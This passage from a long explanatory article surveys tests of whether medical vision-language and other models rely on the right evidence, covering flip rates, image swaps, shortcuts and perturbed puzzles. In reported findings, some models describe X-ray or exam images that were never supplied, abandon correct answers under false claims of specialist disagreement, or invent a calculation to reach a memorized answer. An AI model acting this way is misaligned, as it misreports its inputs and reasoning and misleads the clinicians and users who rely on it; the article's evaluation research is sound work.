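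The problem appears when someone swaps in an X-ray without the finding and LLaVA-Med still answers "yes". Neither a flip rate nor the accuracy on those 80 X-rays would reveal it. *Evidence reliance* is the degree to which an answer depends on the part of the input that should decide it. Researchers measure it by removing or replacing that evidence, keeping the rest of the input the same, and checking whether the answer changes. A paraphrase test instead changes the wording and leaves the evidence alone.

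### Flip rates and image tests in PSF-Med

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran both kinds of test on chest X-ray models. Their dataset, PSF-Med, contains 26,850 questions about 9,785 X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. About four in five ask whether a finding is present. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question, and 92,856 of them (about 3.5 per question) passed a strict check for equal meaning.

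| Flip rate (%) | Boston | Valencia | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, all layers retrained | 3.3 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers retrained | 4.2 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9 | – | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| CheXOne | 13.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| RadFM | 36.8 | 27.0 | – |

The paper labels these as rates per paraphrase, although its text defines the flip rate as the share of questions with at least one flip. It gives no rate for LLaVA-Rad in Valencia because the model was so heavily biased towards "yes" there. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two general-purpose models on the 500 questions that had caused the most flips. On the Boston questions, the flip rate was 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the Valencia questions, GPT-5-mini's flip rate was only 8.7%,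 but its accuracy was 5.6%. Accuracy that low on yes-or-no questions usually means that a model keeps giving one answer when the answer key mostly has the other.

The researchers tested whether stable answers came from reading the X-ray by replacing it in two ways. *Text-only agreement* is the share of questions whose answer stays the same when a blank image replaces the X-ray. *Swap sensitivity* is the share whose answer changes when a randomly chosen patient's X-ray replaces it. They ran both tests on three models, using Boston questions about whether a finding was present. The accuracy figures cover only the questions with verified labels.

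| | Flip rate | Text-only agreement | Swap sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% | 74.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% | 68.4% |

MedGemma-27B flipped least and was the most accurate, but its answers also depended least on the image. It was right 74.8% of the time, and 15.0% of its answers changed when the X-ray was removed, so at least 59.8% of its answers were both correct and unchanged, or four fifths of its correct answers. For MedGemma-4B, the same calculation gives at least 37.6%, or just over half of its correct answers. Both results assume that answers changed at the same rate on the questions with verified labels.

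Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that current models trade off consistency against dependence on the image. Three models are too few to establish this, and CheXagent doesn't fit well, since it flipped most but relied on the image less than MedGemma-4B did. The ranking of the two MedGemma models also reverses between the paper's tables. In the main table, MedGemma-4B flips less than MedGemma-27B on the Boston questions (6.7% against 10.6%), but in the image tests it flips about twice as often as MedGemma-27B. Counting questions instead of paraphrases could explain why MedGemma-4B's rate is higher in the image tests, but not why MedGemma-27B's is lower, so the questions themselves must differ. The image tests used 2,499 questions about the presence of a finding, while the filtered Boston set has 956, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the larger set was filtered less strictly,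 some of its flips may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

Results from within single models are also evidence against a simple trade-off. With blank images, MedGemma-4B's flip rate on questions about presence rose to 44.3%, so the X-ray had been making its answers much more stable. MedGemma-27B's rose only to 15.2%, which suggests that most of its stability came from the text. On 200 Valencia X-rays on which radiologists had marked the diseased region, MedGemma-4B's attention overlapped less with that region when its answer flipped (8.4% on average) than when it didn't (14.2%).

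An experiment that altered MedGemma-4B's internal activity reduced both problems at once. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into thousands of separate features, to look for features that changed when an answer flipped. One of them, feature 3818, was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and almost inactive for "Big heart?". When it was active, the model leaned towards "no". Across 158 clear flips, removing the change in this feature undid an average of 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and completely reversed 23 of the flips. The researchers then held the feature at zero for every question. Separately, they rewrote each question into one fixed template.

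| MedGemma-4B, Boston questions | Flip rate | Accuracy | Text-only agreement | Swap sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Feature 3818 held at zero | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| Questions put into a template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% | 30.2% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% | 33.1% |

Holding feature 3818 at zero cut the flip rate by about a third and made the answers depend slightly more on the image, so a model can become more consistent without ignoring the image. But accuracy fell by 1.3 points, so depending more on the image did not make the answers more accurate overall. Holding an equally active but unrelated feature at zero changed almost nothing.

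### What a perfect reader would score

Text-only agreement of 85% sounds damning, and swap sensitivity of 20% sounds low. But a model that read every X-ray perfectly would not score 0% on the first test or 100% on the second. Suppose a share p of patients have the finding. When a random patient's X-ray replaces the original, the correct answer changes only if one of the two patients has the finding and the other doesn't. A perfect reader therefore changes its answer with probability:

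p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If 10% of patients have the finding, that is 18%. The other 82% of swaps replace one correct answer with an identical one.

Text-only agreement has a similar baseline. A blank image shows no finding, so a perfect reader might well answer "no" to it. That would match the reader's earlier answer for every patient without the finding, so agreement would be 1 − p. If the reader answered "yes" to blank images, agreement would be p.

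| | Swap sensitivity | Text-only agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader, 10% positive, "no" to a blank | 18% | 90% |
| Perfect reader, 10% positive, "yes" to a blank | 18% | 10% |
| Perfect reader, 30% positive, "no" to a blank | 42% | 70% |
| Perfect reader, 50% positive, either answer to a blank | 50% | 50% |
| Model that always answers "no" | 0% | 100% |

A model that read every X-ray correctly would have the same swap sensitivity as MedGemma-27B, 19.6%, if 11% of patients had the finding. If it answered "no" whenever the image was blank, its text-only agreement would be 89%, higher than MedGemma-27B's 85.0%. MedGemma-27B got a quarter of the verified questions wrong, but its swap sensitivity and text-only agreement alone cannot show that it neglected the X-rays. Anyone who reports those two figures should also report how many of the correct answers were "yes".

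A more serious weakness of random swaps is that the score depends on how often a model answers "yes", not on which patients get that answer. The replacement X-ray is a second random draw from the same patients, so a model that answers "yes" for a share s of them changes its answer on 2s(1 − s) of the swaps. If it answers "yes" for 10% of patients, it scores 18%, whether those are exactly the patients with a collapsed lung or patients whose images have a certain brightness. MedGemma-4B's higher swap sensitivity shows that the image affected its answers more than it affected MedGemma-27B's, but not that MedGemma-4B responded to the disease.

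### Swaps that follow the diagnosis

Lotfinia and colleagues addressed both weaknesses by choosing the replacement X-ray according to its label. They gave eight freely downloadable systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions from Boston. For each question about a finding, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient for which the correct answer was the same and, separately, with one for which it was the opposite. They looked only at questions the system had answered correctly with the original X-ray. On these, a perfect reader would keep every answer after a same-label swap and change every answer after an opposite-label swap.

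Their main measure, the *swap specificity premium*, is the share of answers that change after an opposite-label swap minus the share that change after a same-label swap. A perfect reader scores 100 points. Any system that gives every image the same answer scores 0, however common the finding is, because neither swap changes its answers. A system that changes its answers at random also scores about 0, because its answers change equally often after both swaps.

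| Correct answers that change | Opposite label | Same label | Premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, which sees only the image | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Gemma's premium is based on slightly fewer questions than its other two figures. The remaining two systems were language models that received no image, so swapping the X-ray could not affect their answers. The top four systems clearly used the X-ray, but they still kept about half of their originally correct answers when the swap made the opposite answer correct.

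Testing Mistral with random swaps would have given a misleading result. Across all its answers, right or wrong, about 11% changed after a same-label swap and 10% after an opposite-label swap. A model that was always right would have a similar flip rate under random swaps if 6% of patients had the finding. But Mistral's answers changed about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it reversed, so they did not follow the diagnosis.

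The same study shows how much a blank-image test depends on a model's default answer. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three models that use images and also take text answered "no" whenever they answered at all. They therefore kept only their correct "no" answers, which made up 25% to 41% of all their correct answers. Gemma often declined to answer about the cat because the photograph showed no chest. RAD-DINO, which made the best use of the X-rays, answered "yes" to 77% of the noise images. It kept 65% of its correct answers, more than any of the other three, even though it takes no text.

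### The wrong part of the right image

A classifier can give answers that match the diagnosis without detecting the disease itself. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on X-rays, and a classifier can learn to look for the tube. Rewording the question will not expose this, because the tube is still in the image. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes an earlier result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose classifier detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Patients with drains have usually been diagnosed already, so the classifier did worse on the patients for whom a warning would matter most.

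Newer models show the same gap. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models trained to match images with text, and all but one detected pneumothorax better when a drain was visible. The gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision–recall score. This comparison is weaker evidence than an intervention, because patients with drains may also have larger lung collapses that are easier to see.

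*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds training sets in which 75% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax show a drain and 75% of those without a pneumothorax show no drain. Its test sets contain all four combinations of drain and disease in equal numbers, so the drain does not predict the disease. A classifier that looked only for drains would be right 75% of the time on X-rays like those in training and 50% of the time on the balanced test.

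The same drain detector would do well on Lotfinia and colleagues' swaps if the replacement X-rays had the 75% mix. It would be right on three quarters of the X-rays with the disease and three quarters of those without, which gives a premium of 75 + 75 − 100 = 50 points. No system scored that high on the Boston questions, but the highest premium on a second set of questions, about X-rays from Stanford, was 51.5 points. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the replacement X-rays only on the finding in the question, so other findings or devices could accompany it.

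One experiment tested whether models used the right part of the image by blacking out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% of Qwen's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's. A black rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed between 3% and 10%. The marked region therefore mattered more than an arbitrary one, but most correct answers stayed the same when it was hidden.

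Some of the surviving answers may rest on real evidence. When two radiologists read X-rays with the region blacked out, one changed 38% of the answers they had gotten right and the other only 13%. A sign of disease can extend beyond the blacked-out rectangle, and these readers were told to judge from whatever remained visible. The rectangles were also imprecise. Of 120 reviewed by two radiologists, one rated only 58 as covering the main location of the finding, and the other only 47. Like the swap test, the masking test needs a baseline. The share of correct answers a perfect reader would change is unknown here, but the radiologists' figures show that it may be far below 100%.

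Hospital markings are another possible shortcut. Many X-rays carry text in a corner, such as a hospital's name, and if one hospital sees sicker patients, its name predicts disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, cite earlier work in which pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers had learned features of the hospital instead of the illness. They looked for the cause in the 144 attention heads of a common image model, the components that determine which parts of an image the model uses. One head concentrated on the top-left corner in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When software painted over the text with matching tissue, this head's attention to the lungs rose by half on those X-rays and stayed the same on the others.

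Attention to a marking does not prove that the diagnosis depends on it. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a classifier trained on chest X-rays, 5.0% of the predictions changed. The rate was no higher on the X-rays where the head had fixed on the corner (4.9%) than on the rest (5.2%). Disabling three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information about the marking, so it remains when a few heads are disabled. But the results fit equally well with a classifier that hardly uses the marking. Muhumuza and Kalenzi first found the head in a model trained only on everyday images, which suggests that it responds to high-contrast text in general and did not start as a shortcut learned from hospitals. Painting over the text and comparing the diagnoses before and after would test more directly whether they depend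 on it.

Tests for drains and hospital names also require someone to think of looking for them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tries to remove this limit. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the 120 features that best separate X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without, then uses a language model to estimate how likely each feature is to be irrelevant to the disease. The language model receives no labels for drains.

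### When the text is enough

One objection to all these tests is that a model may not need the image. A doctor who reads that a tall, thin young man has sudden chest pain and no breath sounds on one side will suspect a collapsed lung before seeing an X-ray. If a question's text is enough to settle the answer, a model can reasonably rely on it, and high text-only agreement is not a fault.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models from 2025 the questions from six tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images. With the text alone, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Guessing accounts for part of this. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images would score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 62.5% of its original accuracy.

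Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, without showing it any images. On questions held back from training, the model beat every large model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than ten percent. Guessing cannot explain this result, which they attribute to hidden cues in the questions and in the way the test was built.

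They give two replies to the objection. First, the tests exist to measure visual understanding, so a high score from text alone defeats their purpose. Second, a model that relies on images should detect when one is missing and request it, but on a separate set of 200 questions, the commercial models described images that nobody had supplied in more than 60% of cases. This second reply is more about whether a model reports its input accurately than whether it relies on that input, since a model could use X-rays perfectly and still describe a nonexistent one when the upload fails.

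The objection is sound for questions whose text contains information about the particular patient, such as a medical history. "Is there a pneumothorax?" contains none, so a model can infer from it at most how common the finding tends to be. That is useful, and radiologists use it too, but it cannot distinguish one patient from another, and relying on it fails when the mix of patients changes. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, a version of MedGemma-27B that received no images answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about findings. It scored 91.8% on a set where every patient had the finding and 46.4% on a set where about half did. If a model drew on a real medical history, its accuracy should not drop in this way.

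Removing every question that a model can answer without the image overcorrects. Asadi and colleagues' method, B-Clean, dropped a question if any of three models answered it correctly without the image, which left 23–26% of the questions in three tests. With five answer options, three models guessing independently would cause 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions to be dropped by chance. The remaining questions are also the ones that all three models answered wrongly from the text alone. On a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The cleaned score therefore penalizes a model for combining text with the image, even where a doctor would do the same. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores can only be used to compare the models used in the cleaning.

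How researchers remove the image also affects the score. GPT-5.1 usually scored higher when they left the image out without saying so than when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess. An evaluator who relied on the second method would underestimate how many questions the model could answer from text.

### Whether objections expose missing evidence

People with good evidence for a belief often defend it better than people who are guessing. If models did the same, a user could test an answer by disputing it. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Conviction Without Evidence*, using 60 multiple-choice questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, each with a medical image. A commercial model answered every question once with the real image and once with a white placeholder of the same size. The researchers then objected ten times in a row.

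The researchers objected to the model's answers in two ways. In the first, they asked the model whether it was sure and told it to reconsider. In the second, they claimed that three specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a different option, which the researchers had picked from the wrong ones. The table shows how often the first objection changed the answer.

| First objection | Real image | Blank image | Blank minus real, with 95% interval |
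|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% | −10.7 points (−20.9 to −0.1) |
| Three specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% | +3.7 points (−2.9 to +12.5) |

If objections exposed missing evidence, the model would have changed its answers clearly more often when it had not seen the image. Under simple doubt it changed them slightly less often, if anything, though the difference was not significant in an exact test on the same data (p = 0.11). Under the specialists' disagreement, it changed nearly every answer in both conditions. The rate was already 94.4% with the real image, so it could have been at most 5.6 points higher with a blank one, and this objection was too strong to reveal much of a difference. A second model, tested on 38 of the questions, changed its answers less often and also showed little difference, at 34.2% with the image and 36.8% without.

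The sample is small, with 60 questions from one exam in one language, and each comparison used only 54 to 56 of them. Under the specialists' disagreement, the data cannot rule out that blank-image answers changed up to about 10 points more often. The model's first answers also varied by chance. Between two runs with identical settings, 5% of them differed with the real image and 8% with the blank one.

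Most of the answers given without an image also had some basis. On 38 of the 60 questions, earlier runs had given the same correct answer with and without the image, so the text was probably enough. Unsurprisingly, the model defended those answers equally well in both conditions. Only four questions had needed the image for a correct answer. On all four, the model answered correctly with the real image but gave up its answer at the first objection of either kind. Four questions are too few to support a general claim, but they are the ones where seeing the image should have helped most.

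Over ten rounds of "Are you sure?", the model changed its answer about 10 times on the four questions that needed the image and between 6 and 7 times on the 38 that did not. These counts were nearly the same with and without the image. They therefore showed which questions were hard to settle from the text, but a user could not have used them to tell whether the model had seen the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues compared correct answers that changed when they blacked out the marked region with correct answers that stayed the same. Every system that used the image was less confident, on average, in the answers that changed (82% versus 94% for Qwen). This may be because answers with small margins are easier to overturn. High confidence was therefore not a sign here that an answer came from the marked region, though it may still go with correct answers.

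The exam model's comments about its input were more informative. They mentioned the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions, but the model still chose an option on 29 of those, even though its instructions allowed it to abstain. On one question about a heart tracing, its first response described the image as empty. When asked whether it was sure, it described a tracing with an irregular rhythm and changed its answer. Two rounds later, it described the image as seemingly empty and chose yet another option.

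## Answers that stay the same when they should change

A clinic refers a patient to hospital if the notes record both a fever and a stiff neck, which together can be signs of meningitis. A model that reads the notes has learned to detect only the fever. For "Fever of 39°C, stiff neck" it correctly answers "refer", and it gives the same answer for "Temperature 39°C, neck rigid". Rewording the notes won't produce a flip as long as the model still recognizes the fever. But if someone deletes the stiff neck from the notes, the correct answer becomes "don't refer", and the model still answers "refer".

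A model can fail by giving the same answer after the input changes in a way that changes the correct answer. This is the opposite of a flip, where the model's answer changes but the correct answer does not. Paraphrase tests cannot detect this failure, because they only use changes that preserve the correct answer.

Accuracy may not reveal the problem either. Suppose a test set has 200 notes, of which 90 mention both signs, 10 mention only a fever and 100 mention neither. The model is right on 190 of them, or 95%. If an evaluator deletes the stiff neck from the 90 notes with both signs, the model gets all 90 wrong. If the evaluator deletes the fever instead, the model correctly changes its answer all 90 times and seems to work well. Answer-changing edits therefore have to cover every part of the rule. The swap tests for X-ray models replaced the whole image, whereas deleting one sign changes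 a single detail and can show whether the model ignores it.

### Too sensitive and too stable

Early work on adversarial examples concerned image classifiers that changed their labels when someone added invisible noise. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, called this weakness *oversensitivity* and argued that systems for reading text had a different one, *overstability*. A system is overstable if, for example, it treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as equivalent. The sentences share most of their words, but only the first is about Tesla.

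"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" tested sixteen systems that answered questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a few of its words. For each question, a program swapped some names, numbers or adjectives for others, added a made-up answer, and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and the researchers added the sentence to the end of the paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph named John Elway, and the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". A leading system switched its answer from Elway to Dean.

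The systems' average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. Each question had up to five possible added sentences, and each system was scored on the one that lowered its score most. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the same rule, but only to 89.2 with one randomly chosen sentence. Of the wrong answers given by four of the systems, 96.6% came from the added sentence.

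The added sentence does not change the correct answer, so in this test overstability shows up as a flip. The system fails to distinguish between two sentences and picks the wrong one. If the evaluator had edited the question instead, the same weakness could have caused the opposite failure, an answer that stays the same when it should change.

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) edited the questions given to BERT, which had been trained on a dataset where some questions have no answer in the paragraph provided and the correct output is "no answer". A program replaced names in each question with other names of the same type and searched for a version to which BERT gave its old answer with an even higher probability. For the question "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT gave the answer "San Mateo" a probability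 of 98%. The probability rose to 99% when the program replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer".

The search succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. Welbl and colleagues read 100 of the altered questions and judged that 84 required a different answer or had none. Most of the others were ungrammatical or made no sense, and five still had the original answer. Adjusting for this lowers the success rate to about 46%. Like the any-flip rate, the success rate depends on the number of attempts. Before adjustment, it was 44.0% when the program considered 32 random names at each step and 54.7% with 256. The success rate measures how many questions have at least one edit that BERT misses, which is much higher than the chance of missing a random edit.

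Most of this weakness did not show up in accuracy. When the researchers also trained BERT on randomly altered questions labeled "no answer", the search succeeded on only 18.9% of questions, but the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 73.0% to 73.4%. Part of the improvement may come from the model answering "no answer" more often. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 66.1% on questions that had an answer and rose from 76.0% to 80.7% on those that had none.

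Another of their experiments suggests how models learn to overlook details. They trained BERT on questions about quantities using only paragraphs that contained a single number, so it could learn to pick out the number without using the rest of the question. On paragraphs with several numbers, it was right 38.7% of the time. A version trained and tested on a mixture of both kinds was right 69.6% of the time, though its test may have been easier because some paragraphs contained only one number. The clinic's model could have learned its mistake in the same way if almost every training note with a fever also mentioned a stiff neck, because checking for the fever would have been enough to get those notes right.

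### Small changes that turn one digit into another

An *invariance-based adversarial example* is an image altered slightly so that its correct label changes but the classifier's label does not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such images for classifiers of handwritten digits, including one with a robustness certificate. For 87% of the test images, this classifier gave the correct label and provably kept it under any change of at most 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

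Changing each pixel's value by up to 0.4 can be enough to turn one digit into another. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then changed each pixel's value towards that image by up to the same amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit.

To find out whether the correct label had changed, the researchers asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They counted a label as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new one. People agreed unanimously on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

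| Alteration of up to 0.4 per pixel | People agree on a new digit | Certified classifier agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The certified classifier kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, so it agreed with people about as often as if it had never changed its answer. The certificate's proof is correct, but it does not guarantee that the picture still shows the same digit.

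When alterations changed the label people gave an image, less stable classifiers agreed with the new label more often. With alterations of up to 0.3, an ordinary classifier agreed on 33% of these images, while a classifier trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. At 0.4, the ordinary classifier agreed on 51% and the worst of the stable ones on 8%. These comparisons use only about 21 and 37 images, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A further experiment supports the pattern, finding that the larger the changes a classifier was trained to resist, the less often it agreed with people on the altered images.

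A fixed distance does not match the boundary between one digit and another. Suppose a picture of a 3 differs from the nearest picture of a 5 by 0.35 in the pixel that changes most, and from the same 3 on a smudged background by 0.45. A classifier that is stable for changes up to 0.3 may flip on the smudged 3. A classifier that is stable for changes up to 0.45 must keep its answer on the smudged 3, but it must also call the 5 a 3. Any distance that includes the smudged 3 also includes the 5, because the 5 is closer.

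The same mismatch exists in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one picture with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same total size as that change to the original picture. The goldfinch was still easy to recognize through the noise. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of that size will give the pineapple picture the same label as the goldfinch picture. Their main experiments used digits because researchers had not yet made photograph classifiers stable under such large changes.

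*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, gives a simpler example. It describes a classifier that turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the digit. Most small changes in brightness have no effect on it. But a picture people read as a 1 and another they read as a 4 can become identical after this step, so the classifier has to give them the same label.

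### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

A perfect classifier would change its answer when the correct answer changed and keep it otherwise. These two requirements are compatible, because any two inputs either share a correct answer or don't. A trade-off between them arises only when the set of changes the classifier must ignore is badly chosen and includes some that alter the correct answer.

But choosing a better set is hard. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a suitable measure of distance is as hard as the classification task itself. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images that share its label than to any image with a different label. Anyone who had this measure could label a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

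Requiring stability only under smaller changes helps less than one might expect. Even classifiers trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 agreed with people on the altered digits less often than an ordinary classifier did. Tramèr and colleagues use a toy problem to show how such training can favour the wrong evidence. A weak signal of +0.5 or −0.5 always determines the correct label. A stronger signal of +1 or −1 has almost nothing to do with the label in general, but happens to match it 95% of the time in the collected data. An alteration of 0.6 can reverse the weak signal but not the strong one, so a classifier that must resist such alterations will rely on the strong signal. It will be 95% accurate on the collected data, but its answer will stay the same when the weak signal, and therefore the correct label, reverses. The number of bright pixels in the digit images is similar to the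 strong signal, because it helps to predict an 8 and noise of 0.4 does not change it much.

Training on changes known to preserve the answer can partly fix this problem. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training, their stable classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary classifier.

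The text experiments are more encouraging. When Welbl and colleagues trained BERT to detect altered questions, it also did better on Jia and Liang's test, which adds distracting sentences. Its word-overlap score with distractors rose from 66.0 to 70.3, while its score on ordinary questions rose only from 81.4 to 82.1. The model got better both at changing its answer when it should and at keeping it when a distractor was added. Both improvements would make sense if the model had begun to use more of each question.

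Ignoring part of the input can cause both failures, as Jacobsen and colleagues showed with an artificial task. A classifier must decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It still classifies almost all random points correctly.

If a point moves along the outer sphere until much of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored coordinates, the classifier underestimates that distance and wrongly changes its answer to "inner". If a point moves from the inner sphere to the outer one through changes to the ignored coordinates alone, the classifier wrongly keeps answering "inner". A flip test would find the first error but miss the second, because the answer doesn't change.

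### Familiar problems with new answers

If a language model's training data included a well-known puzzle and its solution, the model may repeat the memorized solution after someone has changed the puzzle. Several recent tests alter familiar problems to check for this.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started with 279 of the hardest problems from a popular collection of American competition mathematics. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each. Both versions had a new correct answer, but only one could be solved by the original method. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 18 models tested.

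| | Original problem | New answer, same method | New answer, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The middle column shows that the models were not simply reciting final answers. If they had been, their accuracy would have collapsed as soon as the answer changed. They did much worse on edits that also required a new method. This does not prove that they were repeating a remembered method, because those edits also made the problems harder.

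In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three of them, chosen at random, are sitting together. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The three must still be neighbours, but the one in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. Over 20 attempts, it was right half the time and made this mistake in 30% of its failures.

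To separate memory from difficulty, Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which a model had failed the harder version of a problem but solved an easier one. They attributed 40% of the o1-mini errors they read, and 25% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet errors, to memorized methods. With only 20 cases, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. o1-mini got 21.5% of the altered problems wrong, so if 40% is right, memorized methods explain its failure on at most about 9% of the altered problems.

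Accuracy dropped more on simpler puzzles. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 text puzzles in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level, and altered a key condition in each. In one puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the model has to work out how long they take to meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the original puzzles and 29.9% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. The average drop across more than 20 models was 52 percentage points.

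The models might have treated the altered condition as a typing error and answered the usual puzzle. To test this, Yan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and that their wording should be followed literally. This raised o1's score on the altered puzzles to 41.0%, so the typo explanation probably accounts for some of its errors. But scores were still an average of 47 points lower on the altered puzzles than on the originals. The instruction also made some models read the puzzles too literally. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles fell from 81.9% to 44.4%, and when puzzles asked whether a game was fair, responses sometimes disputed the meaning of "fair" and gave no definite answer.

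The researchers deliberately chose original puzzles that leading models could solve, which makes the drop look somewhat larger than it would with randomly chosen puzzles. But this selection is unlikely to explain a drop of around 50 points on elementary school problems. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may do better.

More recent tests suggest the problem persisted into 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, both genuine riddles and questions that look like riddles but need a literal answer. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the imitations. They reasoned more literally about the imitations, but not often enough. The paper also tested their memory by showing them the first 40% of a genuine riddle. Some models reproduced the rest almost word for word for up to 43% of the riddles, and the models that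 remembered more also solved more of the genuine riddles. This supports memory as an explanation, but nine models is a small sample, and a more capable model might both remember more and reason better.

*ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, then counts how often a model still gives the original answer, which the paper calls "answer anchoring". In one case, the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly worked out −1, rejected it on the grounds that a length in feet could not be negative, and then made up a calculation that gave 20. Anchoring was more common on older test collections than on newer ones such as the 2025 AIME competition. Because models are more likely to have seen the older problems in training, this difference suggests that memory plays a part.

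Most tests that alter a problem don't separately count how often a model repeats the answer to the original. A model that gets an altered puzzle wrong may have repeated the original answer or made a new mistake, and its accuracy falls by the same amount either way. Even a repeated answer can have several causes. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deleted examples from 53 linguistics puzzles and found answers from three leading models that contradicted the remaining text. According to the paper, the models may have memorized the published solutions, relied on patterns from widely spoken languages, or done both, and its results do not show which.

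### Measuring both kinds of failure

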